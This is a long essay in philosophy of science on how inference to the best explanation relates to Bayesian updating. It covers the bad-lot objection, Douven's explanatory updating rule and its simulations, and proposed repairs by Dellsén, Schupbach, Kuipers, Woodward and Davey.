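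A simple case shows what happens when the truth starts with no probability. Somebody tosses a fair coin, but she has considered only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 30% and that it is 60%, and she thinks them equally probable. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 60%. Each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, or 4/7. A head and a tail together therefore multiply the odds by 8/7, so after 50 heads in 100 tosses they are

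(8/7)⁵⁰ ≈ 794

to 1 in favour of a false hypothesis. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses they are about 10²⁹ to 1. She has followed Bayes' rule perfectly, and it has led her to the less inaccurate of her two hypotheses and made her almost certain of it.

She might notice that a 60% coin would almost never land heads as few as 500 times in 1,000, and start to doubt her list. But Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a hypothesis she left out, because a probability of zero stays at zero.

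If she had given the fair coin a prior probability of only one in a million, and divided the rest equally between the other two hypotheses, she would have recovered. Each pair of one head and one tail multiplies the odds of a fair coin against a 60% coin by 0.25/0.24. With equal numbers of heads and tails, the fair coin would draw level with the 60% coin after about 640 tosses, and after 1,000 it would lead by more than 1,400 to 1. The theorems therefore require the true hypothesis to have some nonzero prior probability, however small, and they put no limit on how long convergence takes.

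Doob's theorem is also less reassuring than it sounds. It implies that a Bayesian must be certain, by her own prior probabilities, that the evidence will lead her to the truth. The woman with two hypotheses was certain of this before the first toss because she was certain that one of them was true. The theorem doesn't show that her certainty was justified.

The theorems also do not help us choose between hypotheses that make the same predictions. If two theories give every possible observation the same probability, as Newton's laws do when combined with different absolute velocities for the solar system, the likelihoods cancel and no observation changes the odds between them.

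### "None of these"

People can allow for a bad lot by giving some probability to what the philosopher Abner Shimony called the catch-all hypothesis, the claim that none of the listed hypotheses is true. But to apply Bayes' rule, they also need the catch-all's likelihood, which is the average of the likelihoods of the hypotheses it covers, weighted by how probable each hypothesis is. They can't calculate that average for hypotheses that nobody has formulated.

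Suppose the coin-tosser gives a prior probability of 45% to the coin having a 30% chance of heads, 45% to its having a 60% chance, and 10% to "neither". She then gets exactly 50 heads in 100 tosses, which a 60% coin has a 1.03% chance of producing. If "neither" meant that the coin was fair, its likelihood would be 7.96%, and its probability would rise to 63%. If it meant that every chance of heads was equally probable, its likelihood would be 0.99%, and its probability would rise to 18%. If it meant that the coin nearly always landed heads, its probability would fall close to zero. The evidence and the prior probability of "neither" are the same in each case, so the results differ only because of her guess about what the unknown alternatives would predict.

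She could list every possible chance of heads for a coin, but nobody can list every possible theory of gravity. When somebody thinks of a new theory, its probability has to be taken from the catch-all's, and Bayes' rule doesn't govern that step.

Wesley Salmon's advice was to avoid the catch-all by comparing only definite theories. The odds between two of them depend only on their own priors and likelihoods:

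P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

This works, but it gives up the absolute judgement, so a Bayesian who takes Salmon's advice has only the ranking that Lipton's sceptic allowed.

### A bonus that costs money

Van Fraassen argued in 1989 that IBE and Bayes' rule are incompatible. He supposed that a believer in IBE would follow Bayes' rule and then give the best explanation some extra probability. He had learned from David Lewis that anyone who plans to update differently from Bayes' rule will accept a series of bets that together lose money whatever happens.

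An urn with three balls shows how this works. Either two are violet and one is green, or two are green and one is violet, and the two possibilities are equally probable. A player will draw one ball. Before the draw, she should think there is a 2/3 chance that its colour will match the majority. After drawing a violet ball, Bayes' rule keeps her at 2/3. But suppose she reasons that a mostly violet urn explains a violet ball best, and adds a bonus of 0.1 before rescaling the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Her probability for a match becomes

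(1/3 + 0.1) / (1/3 + 1/6 + 0.1) ≈ 0.722.

The same thing happens if the ball is green. So before the draw, a bookmaker who knows her plan can buy a ticket from her that pays £100 if the ball matches the majority, for £66.67, which she thinks is fair. After the draw she thinks £72.22 is a fair price for the same ticket, so the bookmaker sells it back to her for that amount, and she loses £5.55 without finding out what was in the urn.

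Few scientists meet such a bookmaker, but the argument still shows that her beliefs don't fit together, though not that they are false. She knows before the draw that she will become more confident of a match whichever colour appears, so she has no reason to wait for the ball before raising her confidence.

### Explanation inside Bayes' rule

Most defenders of IBE agreed with van Fraassen about the bonus and denied that they needed one. Samir Okasha gave the example of a doctor whose young patient has either pulled a muscle or torn a ligament. The doctor thinks a torn ligament is the better explanation because children of that age often tear ligaments and seldom pull muscles, and because the symptoms are what a torn ligament would produce. The first reason concerns prior probability and the second concerns likelihood. On Okasha's view, the better explanation is simply the one with the higher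 product of prior probability and likelihood, so its explanatory merit is already counted without a bonus.

This removes the conflict by letting "best" mean "most likely", a definition Lipton had rejected. In the 2004 edition of his book, he proposed instead that explanatory thinking helps people do Bayesian reasoning. Few people can do the calculations in their heads, as the answers at Harvard Medical School showed, but most can tell whether an explanation makes sense. In a 2007 reply to critics, Lipton again called explanatory considerations "a guide to the assignment of probabilities".

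In *Explanation and determination*, Gijsbers (2011) examines three ways Lipton thought this guidance works. People might use how well a hypothesis would explain the evidence to judge how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. They might set prior probabilities by virtues such as simplicity. And they might notice that a fact is relevant to a hypothesis by seeing that the hypothesis would explain it.

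Gijsbers challenges the first suggestion by imagining two people who fall ill after eating mushrooms they picked in the woods. A lovely but far-fetched explanation is that a secret satellite weapon hit them with a beam that sometimes upsets the stomach. If this were true, we would understand their illness well, but we can't infer from the explanation's loveliness how often the beam makes people ill. We learn how often poisonous mushrooms make people ill by looking at people who have eaten them. Gijsbers accepts the third suggestion, but points out that it helps people choose which evidence to collect and doesn't make any explanation more probable.

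The satellite is a fair counterexample to a general link between loveliness and likelihood, though Lipton claimed only that the two go together often enough for loveliness to be a useful guide to likelihood. When Semmelweis considered the priest's walk through the ward as a possible cause of the fever, he had no records of how often fear causes fever and could only think through how it might. Explanatory thinking may well have been his only way to estimate the likelihood, but that doesn't make the estimate accurate. *A Critical Discussion Of The Compatibility Of Bayesianism And Inference* also rejects the bonus, as Lipton does, but finds difficulties with each of his other proposals.

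In *The Heuristic Conception of Inference to the Best Explanation*, Dellsén defends a more modest version of IBE. He thinks IBE mainly helps people find the most probable available explanation, which they can then adopt as a working hypothesis for further research. Since they don't have to believe it, a bad lot, in which every available explanation is false, does less harm.

Weisberg's *Locating IBE in the Bayesian Framework* finds van Fraassen's argument stronger than most of its critics allow. Most Bayesians are subjectivists, who allow almost any prior probabilities that are consistent with one another. If someone who hears footsteps in an empty house gives ghosts a high prior, a subjectivist can't object, and Bayes' rule then settles how confident he should be in a ghost. IBE is therefore redundant if it always agrees with the rule and violates the rule if it doesn't. The paper recommends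 an objective Bayesianism instead, on which some priors are right and others wrong, and explanatory virtues help decide which. That gives IBE a role, but it brings back Voltaire's objection, because someone still has to show that the lovelier hypothesis deserves the higher prior.

In *Bayesianism and Inference to the Best Explanation* (2014), Leah Henderson argues that Bayesians who choose their probabilities without thinking about explanation will often end up favouring the better explanation anyway. Her main example is the backward loop that Mars makes against the stars every two years or so, always when it is opposite the Sun in the sky. In Copernicus's theory this must happen, because that is when the Earth overtakes Mars. In Ptolemy's theory, Mars moves on a small circle whose centre goes round the Earth, and the astronomer has to choose speeds that make the loops come at the right time.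 Henderson suggests that the Copernican explanation is better because it relies on the core of the theory and not on extra assumptions, and that the likelihoods reflect this.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Ptolemy's core idea allows 20 equally plausible settings for each planet, and that only one fits the observed timing. On that idea, the observed timing has a probability of 1/20 for Mars, and of 1/8,000 for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn together if their settings are independent. On Copernicus's theory it has a probability of 1. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the odds in Copernicus's favour by 8,000, without adding a bonus for explanatory quality or assuming that nature prefers lovely theories.

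This reconciliation is the most promising, because it gives a reason, independent of taste, why an explanatory virtue indicates truth. But it applies mainly to virtues that make the evidence more probable. It also changes only the odds between Copernicus and Ptolemy. Copernicus's own theory, with its circular orbits and a Sun at rest near the centre of the universe, was false, and it would have beaten Ptolemy's by the same margin.

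The convergence theorems show that a Bayesian will eventually reach the truth whether or not she gives lovelier hypotheses higher priors, provided that the evidence can distinguish the hypotheses and the true one has a nonzero prior. If the evidence can't distinguish them, the advantage she gives lovelier hypotheses lasts for ever. Loveliness can therefore speed up the search or decide ties, but probability theory doesn't guarantee that it favours the true hypothesis in either case.

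### Does explaining the evidence count as evidence?

In 2013 William Roche and Elliott Sober denied that there was any place for explanation in the calculation. They imagine people who already know an observation O and have worked out how probable it makes a hypothesis H. They then learn E, the claim that if H and O were true, H would explain O. According to Roche and Sober, in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*, learning E should make no difference:

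P(H | O and E) = P(H | O)

Their example is smoking. Suppose records show that 80% (an invented figure) of people who got lung cancer after the age of 50 had smoked at least 10,000 cigarettes before then. A doctor whose new patient got lung cancer after 50 should be 80% confident that she had smoked that much. The statistician R. A. Fisher once suggested that smoking doesn't cause cancer and that a gene causes both the cancer and the desire to smoke. If he was right, the patient's smoking doesn't explain her cancer, but the doctor should still be 80% confident that she had smoked that much.

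Roche and Sober extend the argument to prior probabilities. A prior is usually the posterior from an earlier update, so if explanation added nothing to that update, it adds nothing to the prior. Roche and Sober also doubt that explanation can guide the very first priors, which people set before they have any evidence. For example, the hypothesis that a woman smoked heavily would explain a great deal if she got lung cancer and very little if she didn't, so someone who doesn't know whether she got it can't say whether the hypothesis is a good explanation.

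The smoking example is convincing because the records already contain everything relevant. Suppose instead that a doctor has no records and learns that inhaling a certain dust would explain her patient's rare lung disease, because the dust causes it. She should become more confident that he worked with the dust. Roche and Sober could reply that she has learned a fact about probabilities, that the disease is more common among people who inhale the dust, and that the word "explain" adds nothing. That seems right, but it is compatible with Lipton's view that people often estimate probabilities by thinking about causes and explanations. Roche and Sober's argument about first priors is also less effective against simplicity, since a hypothesis can be simple whatever the evidence. Sober answers that scientists are entitled to prefer simple hypotheses only when they have empirical reasons to.

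Kevin McCain and Ted Poston objected that explanation can make a probability more stable without making it higher. Two doctors may both be 80% confident that a patient smoked, but the one who understands how smoke damages lung cells will be less easily swayed by a few odd cases. McCain and Poston concluded that explanation is relevant in a wider sense than the equation captures. Roche and Sober dispute this, but *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation* (Lange 2023) argues that Roche and Sober's case fails to show that there is nothing special about explanation. On some recent accounts, believing a hypothesis requires a stable probability, one that would stay high as more evidence came in. Explanation can then affect what people should believe while Bayes' rule still determines the probabilities.

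Other philosophers have moved in the opposite direction. In 2025 James Woodward defended inference to the *only* explanation, which is related to the reasoning by elimination that Bird found in Semmelweis's work. On this view, how well a hypothesis would explain the evidence if it were true is no reason to believe it, and scientists need independent evidence against its rivals.

### Douven's rule

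Igor Douven accepts van Fraassen's claim that a bonus conflicts with Bayes' rule, and thinks that people may sometimes do better with the bonus. His rule for updating on evidence E is

P_new(Hᵢ) = [P(E | Hᵢ) P(Hᵢ) + bᵢ] / Σⱼ [P(E | Hⱼ) P(Hⱼ) + bⱼ].

The bonus bᵢ is a fixed number c if Hᵢ is the best explanation of all the evidence so far, and zero if it isn't. Hypotheses that tie for best share c equally. The sum over j keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. If c is zero, the rule is Bayes' rule.

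People seem to reason somewhat like this. Douven (2020), in *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning*, describes an experiment he ran with Jonah Schupbach. They showed participants two urns of 40 balls, one with 30 black and 10 white and the other with 15 black and 25 white. A coin toss that participants didn't see decided which urn to use, and an experimenter drew ten balls from it. After each draw, participants rated how well each urn explained the draws so far and how probable it was that the balls came from the first urn. Bayes' rule gives the exact probability, such as 2/3 after a single black ball. But the researchers predicted people's answers much better when they used the explanation ratings along with the correct probabilities than when they used the correct probabilities alone. This supports Lipton's description of how people infer, though it doesn't tell us whether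 they should infer this way.

To find out whether the habit is useful, Douven compared the two rules by simulation. An urn contains ten balls, each violet or green. Both rules start by giving equal probability to the eleven hypotheses, from no violet balls to ten. For each possible urn, Douven simulated 1,000 sequences of 500 draws, with the ball put back after each draw, and recorded when each rule first gave the true hypothesis a probability above 0.9. Whatever the urn contained, the explanatory rule was most likely to get there before Bayes' rule did. The same was true when he counted only the cases where the probability then stayed above 0.9.

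If every ball drawn is violet and the bonus is c = 0.1, the explanatory rule raises the probability of the all-violet hypothesis above 0.9 after 8 draws, while Bayes' rule takes 22. But if the urn contains nine violet balls and one green, the chance of drawing eight violets in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%, so the explanatory rule would often make people 90% sure of something false until a green ball turned up. Bayes' rule would do this less often, because the chance of 22 violets in a row is only 10%.

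To compare the rules' accuracy, Douven used sequences of 1,000 draws and measured each rule's error after 100, 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 draws. His measure was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each hypothesis and its truth value, 1 if true and 0 if false. At every stage the explanatory rule was more likely to be the more accurate, but usually by a small margin. Bayes' rule was somewhat more accurate on average, because its margin was large in the cases where it did better.

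Douven concludes that the better rule depends on whether people need speed or accuracy, and that his rule has an advantage because they can adjust c to suit that need. He argued in 1999 that people who follow an explanatory rule can foresee the loss to the bookmaker and refuse the last bet.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends Bayes' rule against all of this. He agrees that a sure loss is weak evidence of irrationality by itself, since few people will ever be offered the right series of bets, but he thinks there is a better argument. Before any evidence arrives, a person's own probabilities imply that she will make the best decisions, on average, if she updates by Bayes' rule. The rule discards the situations in which the evidence is false and keeps her present relative probabilities for the rest, so the choice that then looks best is the one she would already have picked for those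 situations. Similar theorems show that she should expect Bayes' rule to give her the most accurate beliefs.

Pettigrew also doubts that Douven's measure of speed is worth much. Someone could ignore Bayes' rule, wait for ten draws, and then become permanently certain that the urn contains exactly as many violet balls as were drawn. This rule is most likely to reach the truth at the tenth draw, so it beats both of its competitors by Douven's measure. But if half the balls are violet, it will be right only about 25% of the time.

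On accuracy, he replies that small gains most of the time don't make up for occasional large errors. Nobody would take a drug that was equally likely to help slightly, help a little more, or do terrible harm, even though it would help in two cases out of three. This is persuasive if large errors do much more harm than small ones. It is less persuasive for a scientist who can easily correct a mistake, and Douven's idea of adjusting the bonus seems best suited to such cases.

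Douven and Sylvia Wenmackers found stronger results for groups, in which each member draws balls, updates, and then averages their probabilities with those of members who hold similar views. Explanatory rules led to smaller average errors than Bayes' rule for most urns. Pettigrew objects that a Bayesian would treat other people's opinions as evidence of what they had drawn, rather than average them. If everyone in the group starts from the same priors, a Bayesian can get the same effect by using the geometric mean instead of the ordinary average. So the simulations compared two updating rules, each combined with ordinary averaging, and neither combination was fully Bayesian.

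In *Inference to the best explanation in uncertain evidential situations*, Borut Trpin and Max Pellert later simulated reasoners who estimated a coin's bias while only partly sure which side had landed up. Reasoners using an explanatory rule became highly confident in the true bias more often and considerably faster than those using the Bayesian rule for uncertain evidence, and they were generally more accurate. In *Testing Abductions From Uncertain Evidence*, Dellsén and Trpin use simulations to compare several ways of extending IBE to such cases. In 2025 researchers applied mixtures of Bayesian and explanatory updating to a harder problem, estimating the parameters of a model of financial markets. The mixtures beat the purely Bayesian method most of the time, although the result depended on the circumstances and the scoring method.

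These results are evidence that a bonus can be useful, but we can learn little from them about loveliness. In Douven's urns, the best explanation is the hypothesis that makes the draws most probable, regardless of how much understanding it would give. One of the eleven hypotheses is also always true. If Douven's rule were applied to a fair coin with only the 30% and 60% hypotheses available, it would usually give the bonus to the 60% hypothesis and assign that false hypothesis a high probability sooner than Bayes' rule would.

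## How can the rule be changed so that the best must also be good enough?

Philosophers who think the bad-lot objection succeeds have mostly tried to change inference to the best explanation (IBE) rather than abandon it. Van Fraassen's mouse example can be used to compare their proposals. A householder hears scratching in the wall and her cheese disappears. She has considered a prank, a hallucination and living cheese as explanations, but not a mouse. If the rule is simply to believe the best explanation you have thought of, she should believe it is a prank.

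### A minimum standard

The most popular change is to add a minimum standard. Alan Musgrave proposed in 1988 that the best explanation must also be "satisfactory", and Lipton's proviso that it be "good enough" has the same effect. Under this standard, the householder should suspend judgement until she thinks of a better explanation than the prank, which is clearly the right result.

But Musgrave and Lipton didn't say how good is good enough. Dellsén also finds that Lipton wavered over the proviso. Lipton included it in his rule but didn't rely on it when he answered the bad-lot objection, because it assumes that scientists can judge a theory in absolute terms.

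The rule could set a minimum probability. Kevin McCain and Ted Poston require the best explanation to be more probable than not, and the prank fails this test. However, anyone who can apply the test can already make the absolute judgement that the sceptic thinks scientists can't make.

The standard could instead be one of loveliness, as Lipton once hinted. That might not exclude the prank, since a determined prankster would make excellent sense of the scratching, the footsteps and the missing cheese together. The problem with the prank is that it is improbable, and a standard of loveliness would take that into account only if loveliness included fit with what the householder already believes.

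Dellsén, in *Explanatory Consolidation*, raises further objections to a threshold of loveliness. Astronomers can see that one model of the solar system is simpler than another, but to use a threshold they would have to say how simple it is, on a scale that also covers the law of supply and demand. A threshold also seems to conflict with the history of science. Physicists had accepted Newton's theory that light consists of particles, so they must have thought it good enough. By 1819 Fresnel's wave theory clearly explained more, so under a threshold rule they should have accepted it at once, yet many held back for most of the 1820s. If the threshold is so high that only the best possible explanation can pass it, there is no point in comparing explanations. If it is lower, an explanation can pass while a better one remains undiscovered.

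The historical objection is the weakest of these, because physicists may have learned from the failure of Newton's theory that their threshold had been too low. The dilemma about where to set the threshold is more serious, although even a low threshold would exclude some terrible explanations.

### Earning acceptance over time

Dellsén's own account starts from the physicists who withheld belief in the wave theory of light. David Brewster, a leading authority on optics in Britain, agreed that it was the best theory available but didn't think it was true. Among other things, it couldn't explain why nitric acid gas absorbs some colours of light and not others. Brewster was willing to use the theory "only as a temporary auxiliary". By the early 1840s almost all physicists had accepted the theory's main claims.

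Dellsén adds a third step to IBE, explanatory consolidation, which takes place in such a period, after scientists have thought of explanations and chosen the best. In this step they ask why their theory has beaten every rival so far. The optimistic explanation is that no better theory is possible. The pessimistic explanation is that a better theory exists but nobody has thought of it. The theory becomes good enough when the optimistic explanation becomes the better of the two.

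Two kinds of evidence can bring this about. New results that the theory explains count in its favour because any better rival would have to explain them too. After the eclipse of 1919, for example, a rival to Einstein's theory of gravity had to account for the bending of starlight. Repeated failures to find a better theory also count in its favour. Dellsén takes part of this idea from Richard Dawid, who argued that physicists' failure to find alternatives to string theory is a reason to trust it.

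This process would rule out the prank explanation. The first neighbour the householder asked would suggest a mouse, and droppings behind the cooker would show that the neighbour was right.

In *The Contextual Theory of Explanation and Inference to the Best Explanation*, Park quotes van Fraassen's complaint that he can watch no contest between our theories and "those no one has proposed". Consolidation tries to judge that contest indirectly, and its success depends on how much we can learn from a failed search for a better theory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that physicists begin 90% sure that a better theory exists and would have a 20% chance of finding it each year if it does. After ten years without success, the probability that it exists has fallen to 49%. If their chance of finding it is only 1% a year, the probability is still 89%. So a failed search is weak evidence unless scientists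 have reason to think they are good at inventing theories, and under the no-privilege premise they have no such reason.

Dellsén's two explanations leave no third possibility, so comparing them is rather like Lipton's comparison of a theory with its denial. Dellsén's comparison is easier because his explanations lead us to expect different things. If there is a better theory that people can think of, someone should eventually find it.

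Even a fully consolidated theory is only the loveliest possible explanation. Dellsén suggests that scientists could either draw the weaker conclusion that the theory is likelier than any other possible explanation, or accept the remaining risk of error, as we do in every inductive inference. Of the repairs, Dellsén's keeps the most ambitious claim about reaching the truth, but it still needs a reply to Voltaire's objection that the loveliest explanation may not be the true one.

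Scientists may also have several good explanations and be unable to choose between them. In Dellsén's example, the loveliest explanation of the origin of life is arguably that it began with self-replicating RNA, but plausible rivals start with other nucleic acids, such as PNA and TNA. He proposes inferring only what the best few explanations have in common, which here is that life began with a nucleic acid. If the RNA hypothesis had a probability of 0.3 and three such rivals had 0.25, 0.2 and 0.15, the best explanation would probably be false, but the shared claim would have a probability of at least 0.9. This doesn't help with a bad lot. The householder's three explanations share little except the claim that something extraordinary is happening in her kitchen, which is false if the cause is a mouse.

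### Concluding less

Another repair keeps the comparison between explanations but weakens the conclusion, treating the best available explanation as only a working hypothesis. Dellsén calls this version of IBE Peircean because the conclusion of Peirce's abduction was also weaker than belief.

On this version, the householder treats the prank as a possibility to investigate. She questions her friends, changes the lock and leaves a camera running in the kitchen, and the camera records a mouse. Dellsén thinks the bad-lot objection has no force here because she can do no better than follow her best idea. That isn't quite right, since the best explanation is not always the best one to investigate first. A friend who spent an evening in the kitchen could rule out hallucination, whereas looking for a prankster might take weeks.

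The larger problem is that the rule no longer lets scientists infer that anything is true. Most realists want to say that atoms are more than a good working hypothesis. The Peircean version gives up the claim that individual inferences lead to the truth, but it may help inquiry reach it. If the householder had believed in the prank, she might have stopped looking. Testing a false hypothesis can turn up a true one that wasn't on the list, which ranking the listed hypotheses can't do.

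Theo Kuipers keeps a claim about truth but makes it comparative. In his rule, "inference to the best theory", scientists conclude that the best available theory is closer to the truth than the other available theories. Kuipers (2005), in *The Threefold Evaluation of Theories*, summarises the larger project behind the rule, which combines Rudolf Carnap's and Carl Hempel's work on confirmation with Popper's idea that false theories can be more or less close to the truth. In *Reply to Ilkka Niiniluoto* he stresses that his rule is symmetric, because scientists draw a comparative conclusion from a comparison of theories, whereas in ordinary IBE they conclude from the comparison that one theory is true.

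By Kuipers's rule, the householder should conclude only that the prank is closer to the truth than hallucination or living cheese. Unlike belief in the prank, this conclusion can be true even if the lot is bad. But it is still doubtful. If there is a mouse, the prank and living-cheese hypotheses are both right that the noises are real. The prank hypothesis is also right that something took the cheese, while the living-cheese hypothesis is right that a living thing is moving about inside the wall. The most plausible hypothesis needn't be the closest to the truth. Kuipers judges theories by their empirical success rather than their plausibility, but evidence can mislead as well, as it arguably did when geologists ranked fixed continents above continental drift.

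The lecture *CR as the best explanation of empirical and aesthetic progress* presents the rule as an answer to van Fraassen's question of why the best theory should be true. It also considers cases where several theories are equally successful. Van Fraassen thinks that scientists can't choose between such theories on grounds that bear on truth. Kuipers disagrees, and draws on James McAllister's work on beauty in science.

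Douven argues in *Empirical Equivalence, Explanatory Force, and the Inference to the Best Theory* that the rule must be stronger for realists to use it. The current rule supports only the modest kind of convergence in Mizrahi's relative realism.

### "One of these"

Schupbach argues in *On the Logical Structure of Best Explanations* that how much we conclude should depend on the evidence. He regards the "good enough" clause as ad hoc and thinks it became necessary only because philosophers assumed that the best explanation must be a single hypothesis, when it could be "both of these" or "one of these". For example, Parkinson's disease can result from genes, chemicals such as pesticides, or both. A doctor who knows little about a patient should conclude only that one of several causes was at work, but with more evidence may be able to infer a particular combination.

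To choose between vague and detailed explanations, Schupbach uses a measure that the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1968. Leaving out a logarithm, which doesn't affect the order, the score of a hypothesis h on evidence e is

P(e | h) × √P(h) / P(e) = P(h | e) / √P(h).

The square root of the prior is a compromise. If we scored hypotheses by their posterior probability P(h | e), vague ones would always win, because "h₁ or h₂" is never less probable than h₁. If we left out the prior probability P(h) and looked only at how strongly h predicts the evidence, detailed hypotheses would nearly always win. A statement that is certain to be true, which amounts to admitting ignorance, scores exactly 1, so a hypothesis beats it when its posterior probability is greater than the square root of its prior.

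Schupbach tests the measure on an example from McCain and Poston. Someone picks one of three coins at random, with 25%, 50% and 75% chances of heads, and flips it four times, getting two heads and two tails. The best single explanation is that the coin is fair, but the probability of this is only 47%, so it is more likely to be false than true. The measure ranks "it is one of the three" higher, because 47% is below the square root of the fair coin's prior probability of 1/3, which is about 58%. After eight flips with four heads, the probability that the coin is fair rises to 61%, and this becomes the best explanation.

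This works well because one of the three coins must be the right one. The householder's list is different, because "it is one of these three" is also false. She would have to compare the prank with "something or other is going on". Suppose she gave a prank a probability of one in a thousand before she heard the noises and 5% afterwards. The square root of 0.001 is about 0.032, so the prank scores 0.05/0.032, or about 1.6. By this measure, she does better to conclude that somebody is playing a prank, which is 95% likely to be false, than to admit that she doesn't know.

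Schupbach accepts that the best explanation may be more likely to be false than true, because he thinks it worth risking error to gain information. In his example, the probability is just below a half, but the measure allows far lower probabilities. People who use it therefore can't claim that their conclusions are probably true, or use any argument for convergence that depends on that claim.

### Eliminating every rival

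Inference to the only explanation has a much stricter standard. Scientists may accept the one hypothesis they have not ruled out, provided that their list of hypotheses was complete. Woodward (2025), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, takes this rule from Bird, who found this kind of elimination in Semmelweis's work.

Even if the householder refuted hallucination and living cheese, she would not be entitled to believe in the prank, because she has no reason to think that her list of explanations is complete. If she wrongly assumed that it was, the rule would lead her to believe in the prank. So the rule solves the problem of the bad lot only for people who can tell when their list is complete.

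Woodward thinks that scientists can do this more often than philosophers suppose. One way is to describe a whole class of theories at once. Physicists who test theories of gravity use the parameterised post-Newtonian formalism, which represents each theory in a large class by a few numbers. One of them, γ, determines among other things how far the Sun bends starlight, which is

(1 + γ)/2 × 1.75 seconds of arc.

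In Einstein's theory γ is 1, and if γ were 0 the formula would give the Newtonian figure. In 2002 radio signals to and from the Cassini spacecraft showed that γ is within a few parts in 100,000 of 1. This ruled out every theory in the class with a clearly different value, including theories that nobody had formulated. It didn't rule out theories outside the class, but within the class it tested formulated theories against unformulated ones, a contest van Fraassen said he couldn't watch.

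Randomised experiments are another example. Suppose that people who take a certain vitamin live longer. The vitamin may be the cause, or something else, such as wealth, may lead people both to take it and to live longer. If researchers decide by lottery who takes the vitamin, they make almost all these other explanations very unlikely at once, whether or not anybody has thought of them. Woodward also uses cases like this to argue against loveliness. "The vitamin prolongs life" is simpler than any explanation that adds a hidden common cause, but no good researcher would believe it for that reason.

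It is harder to rule out the rivals of a whole theory. The evidence for Newton's theory of gravity in 1850 didn't rule out Einstein's. Woodward replies that the two were not really competitors. In his view, a theory explains by describing how some things depend on others, and needs to be approximately right about this only within a certain domain. Within the domain of Newton's theory, the two theories describe nearly the same dependencies.

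This makes elimination possible, but scientists have to know where the domain ends, and astronomers couldn't tell from Newton's theory that Mercury's orbit lay outside its domain. Woodward's rule also doesn't support every claim in a theory about what exists, such as Newton's claim that there is absolute space. Woodward compares his view to structural realism. His view keeps the claim that science accumulates approximately correct accounts of how things depend on one another, but gives up the claim that explanatory power is evidence of truth. For Woodward, as in Dellsén's Peircean version, the fact that a hypothesis would explain something is a reason to investigate it. Bird gives loveliness a little more weight. He holds that explanatory virtues can make one hypothesis more plausible than another, although only elimination gives knowledge.

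### Does the rule need repair?

In 2014 Schupbach defended the simple rule as it stands. On Dellsén's account of the argument, critics blame IBE for what people put into it. From "if it is raining, the match is off" and "it is raining", we can deduce that the match is off. If it isn't raining, the conclusion may be false, but the deduction is still valid. Similarly, Schupbach argued, a false conclusion doesn't show a flaw in IBE if all the hypotheses considered were false.

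Dellsén answers that the hypotheses are not premises. The householder's premises are that she heard the noises and lost the cheese, and that a prank is the best of the three explanations she has considered. Both are true, but the conclusion is very improbable. A valid deduction can't go wrong in this way. IBE therefore isn't inductively strong, meaning that true premises don't always make its conclusion likely. In *Explanatory Rivals and the Ultimate Argument*, Dellsén quotes Lipton accepting inductive strength as a standard for IBE.

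Schupbach sometimes seems to use a different standard, judging IBE on the assumption that at least one of the hypotheses is true. Dellsén shows that some terrible arguments would meet this standard. Suppose that an informant has named ten suspects and the police have cleared nine of them. If we assume that one of the ten is guilty, it must be the tenth. But the word of an informant who was wrong about the other nine is a poor reason to arrest the tenth. Schupbach's defenders could reply that people who use IBE always take for granted that the truth is on their list. Even if they do, van Fraassen's objection was that they need a reason to think it is.

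Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots*, agrees that the simple rule fails, but thinks the objection refutes only careless versions of IBE. In Davey's version, if you are justified in believing that a hypothesis is the best of all the *easily available* explanations, you are justified in believing the hypothesis. An explanation is easily available if you would think of it after a little calm reflection, or could get it from a textbook or a knowledgeable friend. Davey imagines waking to a filthy kitchen and, in a fit of anger, blaming the flatmate he has quarrelled with, without considering that the other flatmate might have done it. He isn't justified because, like the householder with the mouse, he has missed an easily available explanation.

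Davey also considers harder cases, where people have searched carefully. Explorers look for Bigfoot in a little-known forest by day and by night, in every season and with hidden cameras, and find nothing. The best easily available explanation seems to be that there is no Bigfoot there. But the forest keeps surprising them, so they don't seem justified in believing this yet. Davey replies that they also aren't justified in believing that it is the best easily available explanation. To be justified in that, they would need reason to think it will remain the best as more evidence comes in. He says the same about Fresnel's theory in the 1820s. If physicists expected further surprises, they could only conjecture that it was the best easily available explanation.

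This is a good account of why the explorers and the physicists should have waited, but it doesn't make the rule safe. Suppose a historian is trying to identify the author of an anonymous pamphlet. No other records survive, and seven people could have written it, one with a probability of 40% and the other six with 10% each. The historian is justified in believing that the first candidate is the best explanation by a wide margin and will remain so, since no more evidence will turn up. But that candidate probably didn't write the pamphlet. Davey would have to add that the best explanation must be more probable than not, which would bring back a minimum standard.

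Davey's version implies nothing about convergence on the truth. He points out that an anti-realist can accept it and deny that anyone is justified in believing that a theory's truth is the best easily available explanation of its success. A realist who wants to use the rule must therefore show that scientists are often justified in believing that their best explanation will remain the best. Davey assumes this without arguing for it.

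## What does the argument support when scientists and philosophers choose a theory?

Few philosophers have relied on Lipton's objection from the background, his argument that scientists could not rank theories reliably unless most of what they already accept were near the truth. Stathis Psillos came closest in 1996, arguing that background knowledge is sound enough that the candidates it doesn't rule out are a good lot. Apart from Schupbach's defence of IBE, Dellsén could name only two other direct replies to van Fraassen, by Psillos and Iranzo, and he counted both as close relatives of Lipton's. Iranzo's is hardly a close relative, since he rejects the appeal to background knowledge that both Lipton and Psillos make.

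Psillos's example was Fresnel's hypothesis that light waves vibrate only across their direction of travel. A rival hypothesis added vibrations along that direction, and both hypotheses fitted the experiments with polarised light. Psillos thought Fresnel could safely prefer the one that needed fewer ad hoc adjustments, because both assumed the wave theory, which was already well supported. Iranzo replied that background knowledge can also exclude the truth. In 1905 Einstein suggested that light comes in packets, or quanta, and a physicist who considered only hypotheses compatible with the wave theory would never have thought of this.

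*The reliability of inference to the best explanation*, a University of Michigan doctoral thesis, relies more directly on the premise about true background beliefs. It argues that IBE is reliable when people's background beliefs are true, including their beliefs about which explanatory virtues are evidence of truth. Past failures don't count against the method if the scientists had false background beliefs. The thesis follows Boyd in arguing that the best explanation of the practical success of science is that IBE is reliable under this condition. This defends IBE against objections from past failures, but it is less helpful to a scientist choosing a theory now. In 1859 Le Verrier had good reason to think his background beliefs were adequate to explain Mercury's orbit.

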